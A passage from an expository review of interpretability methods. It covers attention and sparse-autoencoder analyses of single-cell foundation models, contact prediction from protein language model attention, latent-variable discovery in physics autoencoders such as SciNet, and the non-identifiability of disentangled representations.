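Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their weights recovered TRRUST pairs, removed some of the heads, and again measured how well attention predicted knockdown responses in K562 cells.

| Heads removed | AUROC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | – |
| Top 5 | 0.704 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 | 0.94 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 | 0.60 |
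| Top 50 | 0.701 | 0.10 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 | below 10⁻⁸ |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 | 0.005 |

Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones, but there may be a simpler explanation. The AUROC is calculated from scores read from attention, and the baseline of 0.704 is the value for layer 13. If the scores still came from layer 13 after the ablation, removing a head from a later layer could not change them. Many of the top-ranked heads are probably in the late layers, where recovery of TRRUST pairs is best, whereas about 14 of 20 random heads would come before layer 13 and alter its input. This would also explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the AUROC at exactly 0.704.

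Removing the top-ranked heads changed Geneformer's outputs 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. The ablation is therefore weak evidence about whether Geneformer uses these heads, and it provides little evidence about whether they encode regulation.

The July version repeats the experiment on scGPT, measuring how well attention recovers TRRUST pairs in three tissues. Removing the top 20 of the model's 96 heads lowered the AUROC by 0.039 to 0.101, and removing 20 random heads lowered it by 0.063 to 0.077 on average. The differences between top-ranked and random removals were within the variation between random choices, so the top-ranked heads again don't stand out. As before, the experiment measured the effect on attention, not on the model's predictions.

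### Looking for regulation in the hidden states

Regulatory knowledge could be in the hidden states even if attention doesn't show it. Kendiukhov (2026) looked for it there in a March paper, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set. These directions are called features, and because only a few are active at a time, each often corresponds to something a person can recognise.

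Geneformer's hidden states have 1,152 numbers. Kendiukhov gave the autoencoder for each of the 18 layers 4,608 features, with 32 active at a time, and found 82,525 of the 82,944 features in use. The equivalent total for scGPT was 24,527. These totals mostly reflect the chosen size of the autoencoders, so they don't measure how many concepts the models contain. A more informative result is that for 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's, the 20 most strongly associated genes overlapped significantly with a known group, such as the genes for cell division.

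Some of the features also affect Geneformer's output. Kendiukhov removed 50 features one at a time, and in the median case the output changed 2.36 times as much for genes in the feature's known group as for other genes. The same experiment on scGPT showed no such difference, but Kendiukhov had to use placeholder expression values for it.

Knockdowns gave different results. Of 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature, but the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors among them. Training the autoencoders on cells from more tissues raised this to 5, though none of the original 3 still matched. Kendiukhov takes this to mean that the limit lies in Geneformer itself. That may be right, but the test had little chance of finding matches because it used only 20 cells per knockdown, an average knockdown changed only 2.5 features, and TRRUST lists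 only a fraction of all targets.

### A network with known regulation

Simulated cells avoid the problem of an incomplete database because the experimenter specifies the regulatory network. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated cells with 128 genes and ten regulators per gene. They trained an scGPT model from scratch on 8 million of these cells, then attached a second network and trained the two together to predict the effects of perturbing single genes.

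They compared the true network with relevance scores passed back through the layers, not with attention weights. To test whether a match was better than chance, they compared each result with 999 rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections.

The relevance of one gene's expression to another's predicted level matched direct regulation slightly but significantly better than it matched the rewired networks (p = 0.001). The relevance scores did not show whether a regulator raised or lowered its target. The changes in the simulated cells matched the network far better, so the data contained information that the scores missed. This may be partly because the model predicted poorly. Averaged over all genes, its errors were larger than those of a baseline that always predicts the same average response.

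The next test simulated a biologist who knows the regulation of only the six genes that respond most to each perturbation. All the scores beat both randomly chosen targets and shuffled perturbations, but none did significantly better on the true network than on the rewired ones. The scores identified genes that respond strongly but did not distinguish which of them the perturbed gene regulates directly. Comparison with variance reveals the same mistake in the K562 data.

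Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also checked faithfulness on models that label cell types. They removed genes in order of importance and in reverse order, and measured the difference between the two effects. Attention rollout scored 0.017 and −0.002 on two language models adapted to cells, which is about the same as random scores, and 0.885 on scGPT. The better version of relevance propagation scored 1.283, 1.085 and 5.140 on the same three models. In a graph network trained on blood gene expression, *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* found that the genes with the most attention tended to rank low on other measures of importance, with correlations down to −0.57.

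### Contacts in folded proteins

Reading attention in the same way has worked much better for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, bringing distant parts of the chain together. Two amino acids are in contact if they lie within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in the folded protein. Protein language models train on the chains alone, by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain.

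In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) studied five protein transformers. They measured what share of the attention weights above 0.3 connected amino acids that touch in the folded protein but are at least six positions apart in the chain. In the best head of each model, the share was between 44.5% and 63.2%, although only 1.3% of all amino acid pairs are contacts of this kind. Vig and colleagues point out that this is an association and does not show that the weights affect the models' predictions.

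Nor does it show that attention can recover a whole contact map, because a head may put large weights on only a few pairs. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, tested this harder claim. They made each head's table of weights symmetric, since contact has no direction, and then subtracted what one would expect from each position's overall level:

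C_ij = A_ij − (A_i × A_j) / A_total

Here A_i and A_j are the sums of all scores for positions i and j, and A_total is the sum of the whole table. Suppose A_total is 100. If a pair scores 0.05 and its positions each sum to 2, its corrected score is 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01. A pair that scores 0.04 and whose positions each sum to 0.5 has a corrected score of 0.0375, so it now ranks higher. The correction removes the advantage of positions that score highly with every other position, much as the gene-level baseline does for genes.

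Finally, a logistic regression combined the heads:

probability of contact = σ(b + Σ_h β_h C_h(i, j))

Rao and colleagues fitted it on 20 proteins of known structure, with a penalty that sets many of the coefficients β_h to zero, and tested it on 14,842 others. For a protein of length L, they took the L highest-scoring pairs at least 24 positions apart and counted how many were real contacts. They compared the results with those of Gremlin, an established program that searches for positions that change together across related proteins. ESM-1b is a protein model with 650 million parameters.

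| Method | Correct contacts |
|---|---|
| Gremlin, using ESM-1b's training sequences | 31.3% |
| Gremlin, using larger sets of related proteins | 39.3% |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3% |
| ESM-1b, plain average of the 10 best heads | 38.5% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on 1 protein | 39.2% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on 20 proteins | 41.1% |

The regression can't have learned how proteins fold from a single example, so the information about contacts must come from ESM-1b. The known structures mainly serve to identify the useful heads, including those in the plain average. Without those structures, a reader couldn't tell which of the 660 attention maps to trust. The fitted combinations of heads in language models needed ablations for the same purpose.

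The result also depends heavily on the model. A smaller protein model called TAPE reached only 11.2% on this test, although Vig and colleagues had found that 44.7% of the large weights in its best head fell on contacts.

### What came after attention maps

Networks trained directly on known structures predict contacts more accurately. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) reports that one of them, ESMFold, gets about 60% to 80% of its top L/2 long-range pairs right on recent benchmarks.

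Zhang and colleagues introduced the Categorical Jacobian in 2024 to find out what a language model has learned without structures. The method replaces each amino acid in turn with each of the 19 others, runs the model, and records how the predictions at every other position change. Pairs of positions with a large effect are predicted to be contacts. A protein of 200 amino acids requires 3,800 altered runs but no labelled structures. In Thorstenson's test of ESM-2 on 200 proteins, 73% of the top L/2 long-range pairs were real contacts. This shows that the model's predictions at one position depend on the amino acids that touch it, which is the kind of evidence Vig and colleagues lacked, but it doesn't show which attention heads carry the information.

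Thorstenson then returned to attention and averaged 10 heads chosen with 10 labelled proteins. On 29 proteins unlike anything in ESM-2's training data, the average got 45.9% of the top pairs right, against 36.9% for the Jacobian, and needed only one run per protein. Both methods did 30 to 36 percentage points worse on these proteins than on the older benchmark, probably partly because ESM-2 had memorised proteins in that benchmark and partly because the 29 proteins were harder. Attention failed in two models that process proteins from left to right. In the larger one, the best head scored 19% on the older benchmark, compared with 68% for ESM-2.

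### Why contacts are easier to read than regulation

When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often harms the protein unless the other changes to fit. Over millions of years, this has left matching changes in related proteins. A model that has to guess a hidden amino acid can therefore do better by using the amino acids that touch it. Vig and colleagues explain the heads they found this way. Gremlin relies on the same patterns. Rao and colleagues note that it also learns to predict an amino acid from the others in its sequence, with an explicit weight for every pair of positions.

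Predicting gene expression puts less pressure on a model to single out regulators. Suppose a transcription factor R raises the expression of both A and B. In ordinary cells, A and B then rise and fall together, and A may predict B as well as R does. A model can attend to A instead of R without losing accuracy, although knocking down A would leave B unchanged. Also, unlike a contact, regulation has a direction, and co-expression alone doesn't distinguish "R regulates B" from "B regulates R".

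Kendiukhov suggests training future models on perturbations, which separate cause from correlation. The simulated model of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues was trained this way and still recovered little of its network, so perturbation data may be necessary but was not enough in that case.

Some of the difference may also come from how researchers read the weights. Rao and colleagues selected heads using known structures and corrected for each position's overall attention level. Kendiukhov's main scores average all the heads in a layer without a comparable correction. Yet the five best heads in Geneformer recover TRRUST pairs with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the average head. A closer parallel to the protein work would be to fit a few heads to known regulatory pairs, subtract each gene's overall attention level, and test the result on transcription factors left out of the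 fit.

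## Autoencoders for simple physical systems: which variables they choose

Claims about what a model has learned are easier to check for a pendulum than for a cell, because physicists agree on the few numbers that determine a pendulum's motion, while biologists don't have a complete list of which genes regulate which. Iten and colleagues tested SciNet on simulated data from four physical systems of this simpler kind. SciNet's encoder compresses observations into a few latent variables, and its decoder answers a question using only those variables. Each latent variable is the output of one unit, called a latent neuron.

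### What the training rewards

SciNet's training objective comes from the β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder. The encoder gives each latent neuron i a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i instead of a single value. During training the decoder receives a noisy value,

z_i = μ_i + σ_i ε

where ε is a new random number each time, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant, training minimises

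cost = (predicted answer − correct answer)² + (β/2) Σ_i (μ_i² + σ_i² − log σ_i² − 1)

The squared error penalizes inaccurate answers. The rest of the loss penalizes storing information, and β sets the strength of that penalty. A neuron with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input adds no penalty, but it sends the decoder only noise. To be useful, a neuron needs a mean that changes with the input and little enough noise for the decoder to tell the values apart. If its mean is 1 for some inputs and −1 for others, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bracket is 1 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1 = 4.62. With β = 0.001, the value used for the pendulum, this neuron adds about 0.0023 to the loss. Keeping it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the average squared error by more than that, so superfluous neurons tend to end up constant.

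The penalty also discourages latent variables that depend on one another. Iten and colleagues show that its average over the data, before multiplying by β, is at least as large as a standard measure of that dependence, so keeping the penalty low keeps the dependence low. But independence alone can't determine what the variables mean, as a theorem in the next section shows.

### A pendulum and a collision

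The damped pendulum has a mass of 1 kg, starts 1 m from its resting point and moves according to

x(t) = e^(−bt/2) cos(ωt), with ω = √(κ − b²/4)

The spring constant κ mostly sets the frequency, and the damping factor b sets how quickly the swings die down. Iten and colleagues varied κ between 5 and 10 and b between 0.5 and 1. They gave SciNet 50 positions from the first five seconds and had it predict the position at a given time within the first ten seconds.

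SciNet had three latent neurons and predicted the position with an error below 2% of the starting amplitude. One neuron varied almost linearly with b and hardly depended on κ. A second varied almost linearly with κ and hardly depended on b, and the third was nearly constant.

This is stronger evidence than a successful probe on a large model, because SciNet's decoder receives information about the observations only through the latent neurons. The decoder predicts accurately for many combinations of κ and b, so it must be using the two neurons that vary.

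The neuron's exact label is less certain. Iten and colleagues describe it as storing the frequency ω and also as storing the spring constant κ. In their data, b²/4 is at most 0.25 and κ is at least 5, so ω² never differs from κ by more than 5%, and a plot of the neuron's activation can barely distinguish the two labels. Because every pendulum has the same mass, the plot also can't distinguish κ from κ divided by the mass.

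In the collision example, a body on a 1 m rod rotates around a fixed point until a free particle hits it. SciNet receives the positions of both bodies before the collision. The question gives the free particle's path after the collision and asks where the rotating body will be at a later time. With both masses at 1 kg, the total angular momentum is

J = ω − v = ω′ − v′

where ω is now the angular velocity of the rotating body, v is the free particle's velocity across the rod, and the primes mark values after the collision. If ω = 2 and v = −1, then J = 3. If the question shows that v′ = −0.5, the new angular velocity is ω′ = J + v′ = 2.5. The decoder therefore needs only J from the earlier observations.

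SciNet's latent neuron tracked J, and the network's error was below 4% of the rod's length. But Iten and colleagues gave it just one latent neuron here and set β to 0, which removed the penalty on stored information. The question they asked largely determined which variable the neuron stored. Any network that answers it accurately from one latent variable has to store J or something that can be converted to J and back, such as J³. A question about the free particle's original speed would have required a different variable.

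### Counting variables without naming them

The quantum example supports a claim only about the number of variables. A qubit is the basic unit of quantum information, and the state of n qubits is a list of 2ⁿ complex numbers, or 2 × 2ⁿ real ones. Two of the real numbers are redundant, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and an overall phase has no observable effect. That leaves two real parameters for one qubit and six for two qubits.

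SciNet received the outcome probabilities of 10 fixed measurements on one qubit, or 30 on two, and had to predict the probability for another measurement. Iten and colleagues trained it three times with each number of latent neurons they tried and kept the best run. The error stopped falling at two latent neurons for one qubit and six for two qubits. When the fixed measurements left part of the state undetermined, the error stayed high however many neurons they added.

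They also proved that a network with a smooth decoder needs at least as many latent variables as the questions require. Without smoothness, one number with unlimited digits could hold several others. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, from which both can be recovered.

In practice, the error for one qubit also fell slightly with a third neuron. One of the two parameters is an angle, and a continuous encoder can't jump from 360° back to 0°. Iten and colleagues say this also makes the individual latent variables hard to interpret.

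### Why a constant step favours Sun-centred angles

For the solar system, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for the following weeks. The data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations covering Copernicus's lifetime, with circular orbits. Iten and colleagues allowed the two latent variables r to change only by a constant each week:

r(t + 1) = r(t) + c

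Training sets the two numbers in c, and the same decoder turns r into the two observed directions every week.

Let φ_E and φ_M be the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. On circular orbits each grows by a fixed amount per week, about 6.9° for Earth and 3.7° for Mars, so both fit the rule. The direction of the Sun from Earth is φ_E + 180°, which fits as well. The direction of Mars from Earth, θ_M, does not. If R_E and R_M are the radii of the orbits,

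tan θ_M = (R_M sin φ_M − R_E sin φ_E) / (R_M cos φ_M − R_E cos φ_E)

Mars's orbit is about 1.52 times as wide as Earth's. θ_M moves backwards by about 2.5° in a week when Earth passes between the Sun and Mars, and θ_M moves forwards by about 5° in a week when the planets are on opposite sides of the Sun. No constant step can produce both, so θ_M can't be a latent variable under this rule.

The rule doesn't single out φ_E and φ_M, however. A combination such as

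r = pφ_E + qφ_M + s

grows by 6.9p + 3.7q degrees every week, which is also constant. Adding the two angles, or subtracting one from the other, works just as well as keeping them separate. SciNet did in fact store linear combinations, and predicted the directions with an error below 0.4% of a full circle. A summary box in the paper says that the two neurons store the two angles, which is a stronger claim than the plots support.

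### Letting the network learn the law of motion

Since the constant step rules out the Earth-based description, one may suspect that it also produced the Sun-centred one. Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, removed this restriction. Their latent variables h follow a differential equation,

dh/dt = f(h)

where f is itself a neural network, trained together with the encoder and decoder. On the same solar-system data, two latent variables again stored linear combinations of the Sun-centred angles, and f came out approximately constant.

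The looser rule would have permitted the Earth-based angles, because together they determine where both planets are and therefore how the angles will change. So the result does not depend on requiring constant steps, but it probably still depends on the network's design. The solver applies f repeatedly to cover 50 weeks, and f is smaller than the encoder and decoder, so training favors a simple law that leaves the difficult geometry to the decoder.

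Li and colleagues also simulated an object moving under the gravity of a much heavier one. In suitable units its distance r obeys

d²r/dt² = (1/r²)(r₀²/r − 1)

where r₀ is the starting distance. They trained on 1,000 paths, and two latent variables were enough. Each was a mixture,

h = ar + b(dr/dt) + c

so neither was the distance or its rate of change alone. They then required the law to be second-order, as Newton's laws are:

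dh₁/dt = h₂ and dh₂/dt = f(h₁, h₂, r₀)

With this requirement, h₁ followed r and h₂ followed dr/dt, apart from scaling and shifting. This is because if h₁ still contained some of dr/dt, its rate of change, h₂, would contain d²r/dt². That is a complicated function of r, so h₂ would no longer be a simple mixture of r and dr/dt.

The requirement alone doesn't fix h₁ as the distance, since r³ also obeys a second-order law. Here the network was trained to predict r itself, which strongly favored that choice. The quantum version is more impressive because the data contained only a particle's probability density, |ψ|², yet the same requirement led to one latent variable for the wave function ψ and another for its slope.

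It failed for a particle with spin, which has two wave functions. In a magnetic field of strength B and a potential V, they obey

ψ₁″ = (V + B)ψ₁ and ψ₂″ = (V − B)ψ₂

Li and colleagues found that the four latent variables remained mixtures. The equations allow this because the sum S = ψ₁ + ψ₂ and the difference D = ψ₁ − ψ₂ also obey second-order laws, S″ = VS + BD and D″ = VD + BS. The observed density is ψ₁² + ψ₂² = (S² + D²)/2, so both pairs fit the data equally well.

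### Variables from raw video

SciNet takes physical measurements as input, whereas *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), by Chen, Huang and colleagues, starts from simulated and filmed video. An autoencoder compresses two frames into 64 numbers and predicts the next two frames. An algorithm then estimates how many variables those 64 numbers depend on, and another autoencoder compresses them to that many latent variables.

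The Levina–Bickel method estimates the dimension of the data from the distances between neighbouring points. If the data lie on a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a surface the number increases fourfold, and in four dimensions sixteenfold. The table shows the estimates for six systems whose dimension is known, along with the range of estimates from four other methods on the same data.

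| System | Known number | Levina–Bickel | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | 2 | 2.19 | 2.66–6.33 |
| Spiral chemical wave | 2 | 2.16 | 2.34–3.08 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.00–2.05 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 3.33–5.00 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 4.89 | 3.15–4.80 |
| Double pendulum with a spring | 6 | 5.34 | 4.00–5.15 |

Rounding to the nearest whole number would wrongly give 5 for each of the last three systems. Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number, which gives the right answer for all six. Rounding to even numbers is reasonable for mechanical systems, where every position comes with a velocity, but it relies on physics that the researchers added. The methods also disagree, so the choice of method matters, and for an unfamiliar system there is no known answer to guide it.

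Chen and colleagues fitted regressions from the latent variables to the usual physical quantities to see what the latent variables contained. The next table gives the errors for the double pendulum with a spring. For comparison, it also gives the errors of regressions from the first six principal components of the 64 numbers (the six directions along which they vary most).

| Quantity | Error from the six latent variables | Error from six principal components |
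|---|---|---|
| Angle of the spring | 7.9° | 14.1° |
| Angle of the lower arm | 14.1° | 28.0° |
| Stretch of the spring | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| Angular velocity of the spring | 70°/s | 171°/s |
| Angular velocity of the lower arm | 163°/s | 397°/s |
| Stretching velocity | 0.27 m/s | 0.59 m/s |
| Total energy | 0.05 J | 0.07 J |

The latent variables clearly hold more information about positions and velocities than a simple compression keeps. The absolute quality of the fit is harder to judge, because errors in degrees or joules don't show what share of the variance the regression explains. Even a good fit wouldn't mean that any latent variable is an angle or a velocity, because any complete description of the pendulum is enough to work out its angles. The regressions therefore test whether the description is complete.

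Columbia Engineering (2022), the researchers' own institution, reported that two of the four variables for the double pendulum corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The researchers could not match the other two to anything they tried, including velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities. For systems with no agreed variables, the method gave counts of 8 for an air dancer (an inflatable figure moved by a fan), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. When the researchers restarted the training, they got different variables but the same number of them.

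Once a network has a complete set of variables, it can mix and stretch them in endless ways without losing accuracy. We should therefore expect different runs to end with different sets, which can all describe the same physics. Columbia Engineering read too much into the result when it concluded that there are alternative ways to describe the universe and used the headline "Alternative Physics". As Kramer noted in *Learning state variables for physical systems* (2022), a commentary on the paper, the variables have no units and an expert still has to give them a meaning.

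Later work tried to make the latent variables easier to interpret. In *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems*, Chavelli, Khoo and colleagues (2024) found that the original variables looked entangled or redundant. They required the latent variables to come in pairs, one being the rate of change of the other, and added the β-VAE penalty and, in one version, conservation of energy. Starting from ten latent variables, they got the right number for all five systems they tested, without rounding. However, they weighted the penalty against accuracy differently for each system, with values from 7 to 80, and anyone studying an unknown system would need a rule for choosing that weight.

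Their labels are also approximate. In the single pendulum, one latent variable followed cos 2θ, where θ is the angle from rest. A pendulum 30° to the left and swinging left has the same cos 2θ, and the same rate of change of cos 2θ, as one 30° to the right and swinging right at the same speed. If the match were exact, the latent variable and its rate of change would therefore be identical in these two states. Chavelli and colleagues compared the latent variable with cos 2θ by plotting a single random trajectory, where such differences can easily be missed.

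Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, avoided much of the naming problem. They trained the latent variables to change smoothly over time, learned a law of motion for them, and used it to calculate properties that don't depend on which variables the network happens to use. Near its resting point, for instance, a pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity w obeys

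dθ/dt = w and dw/dt = −kθ

and swings √k / 2π times per second. For the half-metre pendulum that Chen and colleagues simulated, that is about 0.86. A network that stored θ + w and θ − w would have different equations but the same frequency. Huang and colleagues could therefore compare resting states, frequencies and chaotic behaviour with known physics without first deciding what each variable was. They also found that three variables describe the flow of a fluid past a cylinder, in agreement with earlier mathematical work.

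### How much of the physics comes from the experimenter?

In some systems the designers plainly supplied the concept. *Intrinsic Physical Concepts Discovery with Object-Centric Predictive Models* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network trained on videos of colliding and attracting objects discovered mass and charge. But the researchers had given each object one latent variable for mass and one for charge. Their formula for the force between two objects also multiplied the objects' charge variables, so the force reverses when one charge changes sign. Training found a value for each object, which is useful, but the researchers had already specified how charge works.

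SciNet has no such formula, and Iten and colleagues avoided assumptions about particular systems. They also say they didn't choose examples based on whether SciNet worked on them. But the experimenter still influences the result in less obvious ways.

The variables SciNet stores depend partly on how the training data were sampled. The training pendulums had independent values of stiffness κ and damping b, and the objective favours independent latent variables. Suppose a factory instead made pendulums by setting two dials, u and v, independently, with κ = u + v and b = u − v in suitable units. If u varied more than v, stiffer pendulums would also tend to be more heavily damped. The same objective would then favour storing u and v, because they are the independent pair. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that SciNet found the textbook variables "under the assumption of uncorrelated sampling",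 and say that separating correlated quantities will need further criteria.

The assumed form of the law also affects which variables the network chooses. Li and colleagues showed that Sun-centred angles still emerge under a much weaker assumption than constant steps, which answers much of the objection in that case. Their gravity result supports the objection, because distance and velocity separated only after they required a second-order law. Iten and colleagues suggest trying simple update rules first and allowing more complicated ones until the predictions are accurate. This makes the preference for simplicity explicit, though someone still has to decide which rules count as simple.

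The training task also affects what a network retains, as the collision question did. *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems* (2026) compared training methods on three systems governed by partial differential equations. Networks trained to predict latent variables captured the governing parameters better than networks trained to reconstruct pixels.

The researchers identified SciNet's variables by plotting them against quantities they already knew. This is a fair test for a pendulum, since the network was never given κ or b. For new physics, there would be no known quantities to compare with, a problem illustrated by the two unexplained variables of the double pendulum. Iten and colleagues propose searching for a formula that describes the encoder, but acknowledge that extracting insight from an unfamiliar representation remains difficult.

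The SciNet paper's broader answer is that someone has to choose the criteria for good latent variables. Its criteria are general preferences rather than assumptions about a particular system, which is a sensible defence of the method. But the results then show only which variables satisfy those criteria for the given data and questions, and other intelligent observers might arrive at different ones.

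Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning*, tried to replace these general preferences with a guarantee. They point out that variational autoencoders have not been proven to recover the true variables. Their method uses data from several environments, which are experimental conditions that share the same law but differ in which parameter values are common. A network learns to tell the environments apart, and its latent variables are the quantities required for this task. They prove that, under certain assumptions, r + 2 sufficiently different environments identify r variables uniquely, up to relabelling, rescaling and shifting.

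Duffy and colleagues tested this on a damped oscillator like SciNet's, but with random starting amplitude and phase. Three environments were centred on (κ, b) = (1, 1), (3.5, 1) and (1, 3.5), and a fourth dataset served as a baseline. The learned variables had an average correlation with κ and b of 0.895 on the three environments and 0.708 on the baseline data. A correlation of 0.708 corresponds to an R² of only about 0.5, so recovery was imprecise in practice despite the guarantee for ideal conditions. For a collision similar to SciNet's, the corresponding averages were 0.810 and 0.746. When the encoder had more outputs than the oscillator needed, a measure of how many independent directions it used still came to two, the correct number.

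The experimenter still influences the result by choosing the environments. The theorem identifies the quantities that the environments single out, and here two of the environments raised only κ or only b. If the environments had varied only the factory's dials, the theorem would have identified u and v. Unlike a preference for simplicity, this assumption about the environments is one that researchers can check in the laboratory, because they know which settings they changed.

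## Image datasets with known factors: why a good fit does not fix a latent variable's meaning

Like SciNet, many methods for images favour independent latent variables. They aim to make these variables disentangled, so that each one follows a single factor of the images, such as an object's size or colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) tested how reliably these methods work on images whose true factors are known.

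"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" compared six methods on seven datasets. All six methods, including the β-VAE, are variational autoencoders with an added or modified penalty. Four of the datasets were standard, and the other three were variants of dSprites, a set of images of simple white shapes that differ in size, rotation and position. The variants added random colours, a noisy background or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*. Each method was run on each dataset with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which set the network's starting values, for a total of 12,600 combinations. Every model had the same architecture and ten latent variables, and was trained without access to the true factors.

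Locatello and colleagues then scored the models with six measures of disentanglement. One of these, the mutual information gap, is how much more information the most informative latent variable carries about a factor than the second most informative one. The gap is large when only one latent variable carries much information about the factor.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores, averaged over measures and datasets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than a run with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

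The penalties largely made the noisy values that the decoder receives uncorrelated, which is their direct purpose. But people usually read the means μ, without the noise, and for most of the methods these means became more correlated as the penalty got stronger.

Variation between runs would matter less if one could identify the good runs, but quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also took the method and penalty strength that scored best in one setting and used them in another. The table shows how often the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one.

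| Setting used to make the choice | At least as good as random |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same measure | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different measure | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different measure | 54.9% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The only good result requires labels for the dataset being studied, and anyone who has those could use them in training. Other penalty strengths might have given better scores, and the images are simple by today's standards. But there is also a mathematical reason why a model's fit to the data can't show which run found the true factors.

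### Rotating two latent variables

Suppose a dataset shows balls whose mass and speed vary independently. Let m and s be the mass and speed in standard units (subtract the mean, then divide by the standard deviation), and suppose that both follow a Gaussian distribution. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u = (m + s)/√2 and v = (s − m)/√2

The joint density of m and s is

p(m, s) = (1/2π) exp(−(m² + s²)/2)

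The joint density of m and s depends only on m² + s². Squaring and adding the definitions of u and v gives u² + v² = m² + s², and a rotation preserves area, so u and v have the same joint density as m and s and are also independent standard Gaussians.

If a decoder g draws the right image from m and s, another decoder can draw it from u and v by undoing the rotation first:

g′(u, v) = g((u − v)/√2, (u + v)/√2)

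For a ball with m = 1 and s = 0.5, the rotated values are u = 1.06 and v = −0.35. The second decoder turns them back into 1 and 0.5 and draws the same image. The two models therefore produce the same images equally often, but the first model's latent variables are mass and speed, while the second's are their sum and difference. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to explain why a variational autoencoder that fits its data perfectly may still have meaningless latent variables.

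The rotation can change the β-VAE's training loss because the encoder adds independent noise to each latent variable. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for mass and 0.5 for speed. To match this after the rotation, the noise in u and v would need a correlation of 0.92, which the encoder can't produce. Training then tends to favor mass and speed over u and v. But this advantage comes from how strongly each direction affects the image, which need not match the physical quantities, and it disappears when the two noise levels are equal.

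### The general theorem

The problem also arises with non-Gaussian latent variables. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any two or more independent latent variables z with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions f preserve the distribution of z while making each transformed variable depend on every original variable almost everywhere.

We can build such a function from the rotation. Given two independent latent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, the function converts each to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts back. The pair (0.84, 0.50) becomes (0.76, 0.24). Raising only the second variable to 0.84 changes both new variables, giving (0.92, 0.50). Yet the new variables are also independent and have the same even spread as the original ones.

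Statisticians knew the problem from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from observed mixtures of them. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can be anything. The review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces one way of constructing them back to Darmois in 1952. Given people's heights and weights, one can replace each weight by its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height, so height and the percentile could be taken as the two independent sources. Weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight could be too. The construction can even start from an arbitrary mixture of height and weight. Locatello and colleagues added a construction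 of alternatives in which every variable is mixed with every other.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that more data doesn't help, because both models predict the same data. This is similar to changing attention weights without changing a classifier's output, except that the decoder has to change along with the latent variables.

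The theorem concerns arbitrary data. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that favours the true factors, but their experiments suggest that the six methods did not reliably exploit it.

### Assumptions that rule out the rotation

Latent variables are identifiable only under an assumption that the true variables satisfy and mixtures of them violate. In linear ICA, assuming that the sources are independent and not Gaussian is enough. If m and s are spread evenly over a square, rotating them by 45 degrees into u and v gives a diamond. At the tip where u is largest, v has to be close to zero, so u and v are not independent. Requiring independence therefore identifies the sources up to their order, sign and scale. This requirement is not enough when the mixing can be nonlinear, because a nonlinear function can reshape the diamond into a square, which makes the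 mixed variables independent too.

Khemakhem and colleagues' method, iVAE, uses side information about each example, such as a class label or the time. It assumes that the latent variables are independent once this information is known, and that their distributions depend on it. Suppose the balls come from two factories. Mass and speed both have a variance of 1 in the first, but mass has a variance of 4 in the second. Among balls from the second factory, the covariance of the rotated variables u and v is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, which violates the independence assumption.

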